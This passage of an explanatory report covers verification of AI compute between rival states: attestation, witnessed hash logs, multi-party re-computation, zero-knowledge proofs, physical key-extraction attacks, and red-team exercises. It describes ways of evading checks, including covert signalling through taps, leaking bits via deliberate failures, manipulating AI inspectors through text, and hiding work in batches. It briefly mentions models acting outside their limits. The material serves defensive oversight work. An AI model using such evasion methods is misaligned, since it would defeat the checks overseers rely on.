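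Unreported machines are a harder problem for the rival government, because attestation covers only the machines enrolled in it. The developer could attest 100,000 accelerators perfectly and still train a forbidden model on 5,000 others in another city.

The outsider also has to trust the maker, which could certify a false device or sign malicious firmware, perhaps under orders from its own government. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that the chips had any. If one of two governments distrusts the maker, they might need chips from more than one country, or an inspection method that doesn't depend on the maker's certificate.

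### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An attestation report describes one accelerator at one moment. To show what happened over a year, the site has to keep the reports, but an operator who controls the file could delete an embarrassing one. A tamper-evident log makes such deletions detectable. The usual way to build one is with a hash tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top hash remains.

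An example log has four entries: an accelerator starts with approved software (hash 12), the custodians approve an export of weights (hash 45), technicians remove the accelerator for repair (hash 70), and the accelerator returns and passes attestation (hash 33). A toy rule combines two hashes by adding 7 times the left one to 3 times the right one and taking the remainder after division by 101.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Result |
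|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 219 | 17 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 × 70 + 3 × 33 = 589 | 84 |
| All four (the top hash) | 7 × 17 + 3 × 84 = 371 | 68 |

An inspector keeps only the top hash, 68. To prove that the log includes the repair, entry 3, the operator hands over that entry and two numbers: 33, the hash of entry 4, and 17, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The inspector hashes entry 3 to get 70, combines 70 with 33 to get 84, and combines 17 with 84 to get 68. If the operator had altered the entry so that its hash was 71, the same steps would have produced 89 instead of 68. The inspector doesn't need to see the other three entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

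The operator must also show that a longer log still contains the older one. Suppose the inspector first visited when the log had two entries and wrote down the top hash, 17. At the next visit the top hash is 68, and the operator supplies 84. Combining 17 with 84 gives 68, so the first two entries are unchanged and the others came after them. If the operator had deleted the export approval and rebuilt the tree from the other three entries, the top hash would be 36. The operator would need a number that combines with 17 to give 36. Under the toy rule, anyone can find one with a little algebra, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

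These proofs protect an inspector only against changes to the copy of the log that the inspector sees. A dishonest operator can keep two logs from the beginning, showing its own managers one that includes the export approval and foreign inspectors one that omits it. Each log grows consistently and passes every test. People can detect the deception only if those who have seen different logs compare their top hashes.

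Outside witnesses, which are independent organisations, do this routinely. They sign each new top hash after checking that it extends the last one they signed, and inspectors accept only a top hash with enough signatures. With five witnesses, three signatures are too few, because two conflicting logs would need six in total and a single dishonest witness could make up the number by signing both. If four signatures are required, the two logs need eight, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses into signing both. However, the log then can't advance if two witnesses are unavailable.

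Websites already depend on logs of this kind. After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google designed public logs of website certificates so that site owners could notice false ones, and Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to be logged since 2018. Unlike those public certificates, an AI company's log contains secrets, but the witnesses don't need to read it. If each entry includes a random number, nobody can guess its contents and test the guess, so the top hash reveals nothing about the entries.

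The arrangement also suits a site with a cap on outgoing data. If 100,000 accelerators each sent a 4,000-byte report every ten minutes, they would total about 5.3 million bits per second, more than 500 times the 10 kbit/s cap in the earlier table. The key server should check the reports inside the enclave, so that only the top hash, 256 bits every ten minutes, has to leave.

A log cannot reveal events that nobody entered, and any false entries stay in it permanently. A company can reduce omissions by setting the key server to release the weights key only after receiving proof that the system start-up was logged. Developers could prove mathematically that the key server's code follows this rule. An inspector can test whether entries about training are true by re-running some of the logged work.

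Thiergart and colleagues mention logging in only one sentence, which calls for continuous attestation verification "with tamper-evident logging", and they don't require witnesses. A log checked only by a company's own security team may be enough if the company wants to catch a dishonest employee, but a rival government would gain very little from it.

### The accelerator that SL5 needs

Attestation is one part of confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Even an administrator with full control of the machine should be unable to read or change its contents. The SL5 draft asks for an accelerator that can maintain such an area by itself. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

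| Requirement in the SL5 draft | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators |
|---|---|
| An identity key and key storage that the host can't read | A key fused into the chip, used to verify its identity |
| The accelerator controls which memory the host may read | Memory isolation depends on the host processor |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Hopper leaves them unencrypted when eight chips work together, while Blackwell encrypts them |
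| Only signed code runs, including the programs that do the AI work | Signed firmware, but code verification depends on the host processor |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | A goal of stopping "basic" physical attacks, with "sophisticated" ones out of scope |

The most serious of these gaps is the dependence on the host processor. Hopper and Blackwell can work in confidential mode only with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own trusted execution environment. The owner's program runs there, sets up a shared key with the accelerator, checks the accelerator's report and sends it work. The accelerator usually can't read the processor's protected memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area that anyone on the machine can see. Each side counts the messages to prevent replay, which the challenge prevents in attestation. The design is sound unless someone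 breaks into the processor's protected area and takes over the program that controls the accelerator.

NVIDIA has blocked some indirect ways of accessing or spying on its accelerators. Most servers contain a small management computer that lets technicians control the whole machine remotely, even when the main system is off. In confidential mode, the accelerator gives this computer only basic information about its own health. It also disables a common debugging port and the performance counters that a spy could use to guess what a program is doing.

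Thiergart and colleagues point out that signing individual programs doesn't stop a hostile host from misusing them in combination. Suppose one approved program moves weights into working memory and another copies working memory to the host as a finished result. Each is harmless in its proper place, but the host can collect the weights by running one right after the other. The firmware could prevent this by allowing only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also doesn't require the user to trust the host processor. Alternatively, a company could merge many small steps into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks. It wouldn't have to wait for a new chip, but its code would be harder to write and change. It is an open question whether either method is practical for training and research.

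### Newer chips

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which the company says is "now in full production", closes some of these gaps. Each rack has 72 accelerators and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors, so it doesn't need an Intel or AMD host. NVIDIA says the whole rack forms one trusted execution environment, with encryption between processors, between accelerators, and on connections to other devices. NVIDIA's attestation service can compare the firmware, drivers and running workload with reference measurements, and can also serve sites with no outside connection.

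These are the vendor's claims, and the design still requires the user to trust the host processor. A frontier training run also needs far more than one rack. NVIDIA estimates that training a model with 10 trillion parameters in a month would take about 16,000 Rubin accelerators, or 222 full racks. Every accelerator has to attest, and so do the processors and switches between them.

In a June talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed remaining problems with attestation, including inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. They also said that the industry must find ways to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part. Two hundred racks offer many opportunities for both attacks, even if each component is genuine.

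Outside experts have trouble checking such systems. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning systems conference MLSys, describes NVIDIA's confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test whether data stayed protected on its way between processor and accelerator, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A state intelligence service could do the same work and would not report what it found. The European standards body ETSI published a specification in May 2026, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, but common requirements don't by themselves let outsiders inspect a proprietary design.

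### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the newest trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. In some cases, the researchers obtained the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines in trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't running. The key server can't detect the forgery, because the signature is valid and the report answers a fresh challenge.

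The researchers also used extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI work without its protections. In comments published by SecurityWeek, they explained that NVIDIA's system relies on the protected area of the Intel or AMD processor for its trust, so the attack on the processor also breaks the accelerator's attestation, without breaking the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues warned about this dependence.

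The processor makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the research, says the work did not change Intel's earlier statement that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason and says AMD planned no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another group of researchers. Even so, a vendor may fix a flaw that requires physical access. AMD did this in December 2025, when it released fixes for several processor families for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

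Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but in NVIDIA's document, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks as a goal. Their examples include devices that tap the connection between a processor and its memory. However, they leave the protection of the host's memory to the processor makers, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's document could wrongly believe that the host's memory is protected against these attacks. Before buying Vera Rubin, a company should ask NVIDIA which physical attacks the complete rack can withstand.

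The vendors' position is reasonable for the market they had in mind. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company worries about hackers and curious administrators, and can rely on the company to keep intruders from tampering with the machines. An SL5 site has even better physical security, so attestation remains useful there against attacks over the network. The rival government can't rely on the site's physical security, because the party it suspects runs the site and can take a server to a laboratory for a month.

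The tamper protection in the SL5 draft would help, because a chip that erases its identity key when someone opens it can't sign another report. The host processor needs the same protection for as long as the accelerator depends on it. Until such hardware exists, frequent attestation and witnessed logs are a partial substitute. If every machine has to report every ten minutes, taking one to a laboratory leaves a gap in the log that the operator must explain.

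The daily repairs would provide a convenient explanation. An operator could also extract the keys from a new machine before it entered the log. Inspectors would therefore have to watch new machines being installed, seal them, and treat any that return from repair as new. They should also look for an identity that appears in two places at once, which would suggest that someone has copied its key.

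## Having several outside parties check the record

A developer can enter false descriptions of what its machines did even in a log that nobody can rewrite. To catch this, someone outside the company has to pick an entry, repeat the work it describes and compare the results. A single outsider isn't enough in the opening case, because the developer would have to trust that outsider with its secrets and the rival government would have to take the outsider's word. Multi-party verification divides the checking among several organisations that don't need to trust the operator or one another.

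*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, sets out a design for doing this between rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI. He released the paper in 2026 as a working draft to attract criticism, and the full system has not been built.

### From a hash to an agreed finding

The design continuously collects evidence through network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, but examines only a random sample of it. In the opening case, the procedure would run roughly as follows.

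1. A group of a few hundred accelerators exchanges data with the rest of the world over one cable, which passes through a tap. The tap hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it, and nobody can reprogram it.
2. The hashes leave the site for the rival government on an optical fibre that also feeds a copy to the developer. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
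3. The developer keeps the traffic, along with a manifest that describes each stretch of it, such as "the model's reply to request 5,012".
4. Later, the outsiders choose some of the hashes at random and send their choice into the site over a one-way link.
5. The developer puts the matching traffic into a sealed room on the site, with the details needed to repeat the work.
6. Three small computer clusters in the room each check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the model. The developer trusts one cluster, the rival trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
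7. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, a short finding leaves the room and both sides see it. When there is no problem, it need only list the hashes they checked.

The developer has to commit to every record before it knows which ones the outsiders will pick. If it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different result, either the developer described the work falsely or there was a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate.

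Cankaya has the verifier choose the samples. Several verifiers could choose together, so that none of them can steer the choice towards records it wants to see. Each picks a secret number, publishes its hash, and reveals the number once all the hashes are published. Suppose there are 1,000 records, numbered from 0, and the secret numbers are 412, 87 and 655. They add up to 1,154, which leaves a remainder of 154 when divided by 1,000, so the parties check record 154. The choice is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal. In practice, the numbers would be long enough that nobody could guess them from their hashes. Refusing to reveal a number must count as breaking the rules, because otherwise a party could block any draw it disliked.

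A successful re-run shows only that the developer described the work correctly, so someone still has to judge whether the agreement allowed it. Comparing the model's hash with a list of approved models is easy, but deciding whether a series of experiments was forbidden research means reading them. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this inside the sealed room and return only a brief verdict. However, the developer could try to manipulate the inspectors through the text they read, as a requester could with an AI approver.

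### Why each side brings its own computer

Cankaya thinks rival states should stop trying to build a single computer they all trust, even though it would be simpler than three clusters. Researchers have shown that a chip maker can plant a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and that such a backdoor is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

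In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only parts that do no computing. For example, a fibre splitter can be two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors from either side can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

Re-running a large model takes powerful accelerators, which the rival may not trust even in its own cluster. Cankaya therefore has a small, simple computer control them. This computer sends the accelerators the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, then compares their output with that result itself. Without the claimed result, a corrupted accelerator can pass the check only by doing the computation. It could still be rigged to return a wrong answer and cause a false alarm.

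### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the outside parties check n records at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − p)^n. If 1 record in 1,000 is false and they check 3,000, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya's example is a company whose 200,000 accelerators answer 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of those requests, or one in 5.7 million, gives the same 95%.

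Rare violations take far more samples to detect. If 1 record in 100 million is false, the outsiders need about 300 million samples for the same confidence. At Cankaya's company, that rate would still mean 170 false records a day. To have a 95% chance of catching one particular false record, the outsiders would have to check 95% of all records.

| Share of records that are false | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
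|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Sampling therefore works against violations that take a lot of computing. If the developer secretly devoted 1% of its machines to forbidden research, about 1% of the records would probably be false, and 300 samples would likely be enough to find one. Sampling would probably miss a single request for help with a weapon, because it leaves only one record.

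Cankaya also relies on the cheater's need to stay hidden. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. A government that cheats every day and faces a 10% chance of detection each time has a 96% chance of being caught within 30 days. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who needs to cheat only once or doesn't mind being found out afterwards, such as a thief who has already copied the weights.

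The outside parties can check a larger share of the records that would matter most, such as those the manifest lists as training. But someone cheating would label forbidden work as something routine, so part of the sample has to come from all the records.

### When honest records don't match

So far the calculation has assumed that honest records always pass. If 0.1% of them fail for innocent reasons, 3,000 samples produce about three false alarms, and an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one.

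The outsiders could act only when they find seven or more mismatches. They would then act against an honest developer in about 3% of audits. But a developer that had falsified 1 record in 1,000 would produce about six mismatches on average, three innocent and three from falsified records, and would reach seven only 39% of the time. With 30,000 samples and a threshold of 45, the outsiders would act against the honest developer less than 1% of the time and against the one that falsified records about 98% of the time. An innocent mismatch rate as low as 0.1% can thus require an audit ten times as large.

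Innocent mismatches arise because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it handles at once. A small difference in the result can change which word the model produces.

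Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which the same model gave 80 different replies to one prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always chose the most likely token. In their method, the checker receives the finished reply and the operator's random seed, and predicts each token from the ones before it. More than 98% of tokens then match. That is still too few to require every token to match, because if 2% of tokens mismatched independently, only about 1 in 400 honest replies of 300 tokens would pass.

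They therefore measure how far each token departs from the checker's prediction and compare the average with that of honest runs. After 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the full version. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from a mixture of accelerators, so an agreement that lets the developer use many kinds of hardware makes cheating harder to detect. For one of the three models, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting, though other ways of combining the scores could.

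Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the checkers can avoid this tolerance. He got results identical to the last bit whenever he fixed the accelerator type, the weights, the software, how the model was divided among accelerators, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to integers, whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

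Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the accelerators' rounding. It exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values of a 4-billion-parameter model. The program covers only NVIDIA accelerators, does not cover training, and does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. Cankaya also designed the verification system, so the program isn't independent support for it. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever hardware and software vary.

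Another option is to run the model in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and accelerators. But the developer would have to use the whole-number version for its real work as well as for the audit.

Even exact methods leave some innocent failures, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Another re-run clears the mismatch if the fault happened during the first re-run, but not if it happened during the original work. A cheater can also blame a mismatch on this kind of fault. The parties should therefore measure the normal failure rate in trials and agree on a threshold before the first real audit.

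### Three checkers with one blind spot

If three teams each miss a given violation 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all three miss it, the total probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, which is about seven times as high.

Hiring more teams barely helps. A fourth team lowers the figure to 5.2%, and even a hundred teams couldn't lower it below 5%. Keeping three teams but halving the chance of the shared flaw lowers it to 3.3%. Money for another team is therefore better spent on making the existing teams more different from one another.

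Cankaya requires the three clusters to have different supply chains, hardware and software. Exact re-computation makes this difficult because all three have to reproduce the same rounding bit for bit, and the easiest way to do that is to copy one emulator to all of them. A bug in that emulator could then let the same false record pass all three checks. Having each party write its own emulator from a common specification would be safer, but it would be slow, and the parties would have to resolve many small differences before the first audit.

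Different machines can also be given the same flawed evidence. All three clusters receive traffic from the same developer, captured by the same tap. If someone has wired a second cable around the tap, even perfect re-runs on all three clusters will miss the traffic it carries. Some of the outside parties should therefore examine other evidence, such as electricity use or the cabling.

### When the checkers disagree

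In Cankaya's design, nothing leaves the sealed room unless all three clusters agree. A two-of-three rule would be more convenient, but it would let the rival and a corrupt third party release the developer's secrets as a "finding". Under the unanimous rule, the developer's cluster can block an honest finding, but not without being noticed, because a missing result starts an investigation.

Deliberate failures can also leak information. A cluster that holds the developer's secrets could fail when a certain bit is 1 and work normally when it is 0, so each failure might reveal one bit. The parties should agree on how many failures to tolerate. At three failures a year, leaking a 256-bit encryption key one bit at a time would take 85 years. If there are three failures in a week, the parties should stop the audits until someone finds the cause.

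Cankaya leaves the investigation undefined because it is partly political. The parties could begin with the steps that reveal the least: repeating the run, replacing the suspect hardware, and bringing in a fourth machine. People from both sides would look at the disputed record only if none of these steps settled the dispute.

### Re-computation, proofs and inspectors

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that a committed model produced a given output without revealing the weights. If such proofs were good enough, the rival would not need a computer in the sealed room.

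The proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the developer claims that the grid of numbers with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the grid with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the grid with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 2. Applying the second grid to them gives 17 and 23, and applying the first grid to that gives 63 and 143. Applying the claimed answer to 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 145, and the results would not have matched. For large grids, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Proof systems use related random tests, but the checker sees only hashes and a limited set of values, and a zero-knowledge system also masks those values.

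Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that making the proof is the step that takes the most computation. They warn that published figures are not directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, security and input length. The table draws on their survey and on *Sable* (2026), in which Solberg describes his own system and Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Work proved | Time on one accelerator | Size of proof | Hides weights |
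|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

The cost of proving a sample of 3,000 records is already modest. Sable would need about 77 hours on one accelerator, which would cost $192 at the 6.4 cents per proof that Solberg calculates. Running the same records without proofs takes under two hours, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the work it covers.

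The proofs have other weaknesses. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like his would reveal a model's secret weights, which would take less than a week at 3,000 proofs a day. He intends the present version for models whose weights are already public. The proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's only 86% of the time on one standard text. If the developer runs the original and proves the whole-number version, the proof is valid but covers the wrong computation.

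FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the most likely next token after a stretch of text. According to Solberg, it doesn't check random choices between tokens, and it accepts a reply that the operator cut short as a valid shorter reply. Solberg's system competes with Anthropic's, but he acknowledges FlashProve's advantages in proof size, speed and secrecy. In *FlashProve-Next*, an unrelated preprint, independent researcher Song (2026) claims to prove ordinary rounded arithmetic with no false rejections in tests, but lists part of the secrecy argument for the newest version as unfinished.

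Faster methods keep less of the model secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but the method's proof includes some of the model's weights.

Training is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, instead of proving every training step. The proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. A rival government could use this method to confirm that a declared model exists and performs as stated, but not which data or methods went into it.

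Re-computation takes less computing power than either kind of proof. The checker already has the whole reply and can process its tokens in parallel, which Karvonen and colleagues put at three to five times faster than writing it. Cankaya estimates that exact emulation on ordinary processors would take three large server chips for 3,200 average-length conversations a day, and at least ten times as many once the work of imitating the rounding is included. His highest estimate, for ten times as many conversations of 100,000 tokens each, is 2,750 chips on the same basis.

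Inspectors can count machines, follow cables and open racks, which neither method can do. Arms control provides a precedent. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles at the gate that were big enough to hold a banned missile, without needing free access to the factory floor. A gate check would work much less well at an AI site because model weights fit on a disk, but accelerators arrive by the truckload and are easier to count.

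| | Re-computation | Zero-knowledge proofs | On-site inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Less than the sampled work, or at least 30 server chips for emulation | From about 40 times the sampled work for Sable | $1.5 million a year for two posts staffed around the clock, at the wage assumed earlier |
| Secrecy | A rival's machine handles secrets inside a sealed room | Best, if the proof really hides the weights | People see the building and its equipment |
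| Maturity | Tested on open models, no complete system | Working research software | Long used in arms control, new to AI |

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years, but says many of the methods discussed are not yet ready for use at scale. For now, re-computation looks like the better main check, with inspectors to confirm the wiring. Proofs would become the better choice where a developer refuses to let a rival's computer handle its weights, and such refusals may be common.

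### Getting a finding out of a sealed site

The SL5 draft allows no connection to an outside network, but Cankaya's design needs one line for hashes going out and another for requests coming in. The design also puts equipment from a hostile government inside the building. A malicious tap could send the right hashes and hide a message in the brightness, colour or timing of its light.

In Cankaya's proposal, the developer converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes changes in brightness and colour. The developer then sends the hashes on at times it chooses. The rival's device receives a copy of the result, so it can detect whether the developer has altered anything. The incoming line uses a data diode, and the developer monitors it for signals travelling in the wrong direction.

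The hashes use little bandwidth if a hash tree combines them into one top hash, as in the logs described earlier. Proofs use much more. A 19-megabyte FlashProve proof would take about four hours to send through the 10 kbit/s cap in the earlier example, and 3,000 of them would take more than a year. The outsiders would have to check the proofs inside or carry them out on disks, but the guards should stop anyone leaving with a disk full of random-looking numbers.

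A site that wants no outside data connection could use paper. A top hash is 64 characters long, so an inspector can copy it from a screen once a day, and the finding "3,000 records checked, no violation" fits on a card. The tap would have to keep its running total in a sealed case so that the developer couldn't rewrite records made since the inspector's last visit.

The sealed room is harder to reconcile with the SL5 draft. Its computers read the model's weights, so the draft would require the room to be a Weight Enclave. But a cluster built by a rival state could hardly pass the draft's supplier checks, so the developer would need a formal exception. Cankaya notes that even a few bits leaked from this room could matter, but that it may be as small as three racks, so the developer can guard it far more strictly than the main hall. As with broken parts from the main hall, the parties would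 have to destroy the room's machines on site, with both sides watching, instead of sending them home.

### Machines and work that nobody declared

Sampling only checks records that exist, so it would miss the 5,000 undeclared accelerators in the earlier example, as attestation would. At 120 kilowatts per rack of 72, they would draw about 8 megawatts, which is easy to overlook in a country's electricity statistics. Finding them depends on chip sales records, informants and intelligence services.

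A developer can also hide work on declared machines, for instance by slipping extra requests into a batch. Cankaya found that changing the batch size often changes the rounding errors, so re-computation can show that the declared batch size was false. This doesn't always work. In his tests, batch size no longer affected how the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses software that gives the same result for any batch size. An agreement could require software whose results vary with batch size.

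The outsiders can also test whether a machine has room for hidden work by filling its memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that still holds a hidden model has no space for all the data, so it must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. The test interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes the disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

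The largest gap in these methods is training. Accelerators that train a model together exchange far more data than those that answer requests, so either the monitored group has to cover the whole cluster or the taps have to sample very fast internal links. Some common training software also adds up results in an unpredictable order. So the methods are most advanced for models in use, while the rival government may care more about models in training.

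### What "continuous" means for each check

Few of these checks run all the time, even in a system that its designers call continuous.

| Check | All the time | Now and then |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Hash all traffic on the cable | Inspectors examine the splitters and other optical parts |
| Re-computation | The developer stores the traffic and updates the manifest | The outsiders draw a sample, perhaps daily |
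| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nothing, unless the developer proves every reply | The developer proves the sampled records |
| Guards and sensors | Watch visitors, the outer boundary, the taps' cabling and stray signals | Both sides test the sensors |
| Memory tests | Nothing | The outsiders interrupt a few machines without warning |

Proving every reply with a system like Sable would take more than 40 times the computing needed to generate the replies, so for now proofs also have to rely on samples. The interval between samples limits how soon anyone learns of a violation. If the outside parties sample once a month, a developer whose model designs its successor could make a month of forbidden progress before the first mismatch. Sampling daily takes more resources but leaves less of that progress to undo.

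The developer has to keep the traffic for as long as the outsiders may ask for it. At the 10 kbit/s cap, a year of outgoing traffic takes up only 39 gigabytes, so the developer could store it for decades. Incoming data would take more space. Long storage also lets the outsiders examine old records with better software, so anyone who cheats today risks being caught by tests developed later.

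## Testing the defences with regular red-team exercises

Re-running old records can show what a company's machines did, but only a test attack can show what would happen if a capable attacker tried to get in. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet written the part of their standard that covers such tests. Nuclear plants and banks have had rules for them for years, and an AI company can borrow from both.

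### Four targets

An exercise at the developer's site in the opening case could test the site and its guards, the network, the AI system's safeguards, or the equipment outsiders use to verify the company's claims. Each of these targets needs different testers.

| Target | Who attacks | What access they get | When they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and guards | A trained mock attack force from outside the company | Floor plans, guard positions, simulated weapons | They reach a rack before the guards stop them |
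| Network | Outside security testers | An ordinary employee's account, and more help if they get stuck | They get a decoy file or key out of the Weight Enclave |
| AI system's safeguards | Subject experts and a public testing institute | A normal user's access in one round, and filters switched off in another | They get usable forbidden help, or the model acts outside its limits |
| Verification equipment | A team from the developer and, separately, a team from the rival | The developer's machines, or the rival's cluster in the sealed room | They hide work from the outsiders, or leak a secret to them |

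Verification equipment needs two teams because each side fears a different attack. The rival wants to know whether the developer could cheat, and only engineers who know the developer's machines can test this properly. They might secretly run undeclared work on 1% of the accelerators and see whether the outside parties notice. By the earlier calculation, 300 samples should expose this 95% of the time, so over 20 exercises the outside parties should miss about one. Four or more misses would suggest a fault in the equipment or the sampling, because that many would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

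A developer caught doing undeclared work could claim that it was a red-team exercise. To prevent this, the developer can write a plan for each exercise and give the plan's hash to the outside parties beforehand. If the outside parties find undeclared work and the developer can't produce a plan that matches one of the hashes, the work was not an exercise.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have to fight off a mock attack every three years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these force-on-force inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors tour the site, count the defenders and use a model of the plant to play through attacks. Then, with help from active-duty members of U.S. Special Operations Command, they write scenarios that target possible weak points. The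 scenarios stay within the design-basis threat, an official description of the attackers that every plant must be able to stop.

A mock adversary force then carries out the attack with simulated weapons and explosives. It tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second force fights the mock attackers while the plant's normal guards stay on duty and take no part, so a real attacker can't use the exercise as cover.

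The commission grades each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. An exercise is marginal if the guards prevented the worst outcome, but only after the attackers had "destroyed" some of the equipment they were targeting. It is indeterminate if a problem, such as a failure to control the exercise, distorted the result too much for the commission to judge it.

In 2025 the commission held 33 exercises at 18 sites. It graded 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding stopped three more. From 2018 to 2025 it graded eight exercises as ineffective, never more than two in a year, and all eight led to findings of "very low" security significance. Outsiders can't judge whether such a surprisingly mild label is fair for a failed defence, because the commission keeps the details from the public.

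The power plants did worse on computer security, where 26 inspections produced 41 of the year's 61 security findings, while 18 force-on-force inspections produced only five. The commission began these cybersecurity inspections in 2022 but has completed seven three-year cycles of mock attacks, and it expects cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants gain experience. An AI company starts without that experience in either cybersecurity inspections or mock attacks.

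A plant must know about an exercise in advance because it provides the second guard force, and it can use the warning to prepare. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found that plants had used more guards in exercises than on a normal day. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before an exercise. Good results in these exercises were therefore weak evidence of how well the guards would perform on an ordinary night.

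The commission plans to give plants a larger role in planning and running the exercises. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it intends to observe a single exercise run by the plant itself. This may be a sensible way to save resources where the regulator trusts the operator to want good security, but it would be a poor model for the opening case, where the rival doubts the operator's word.

### Covert tests of European banks

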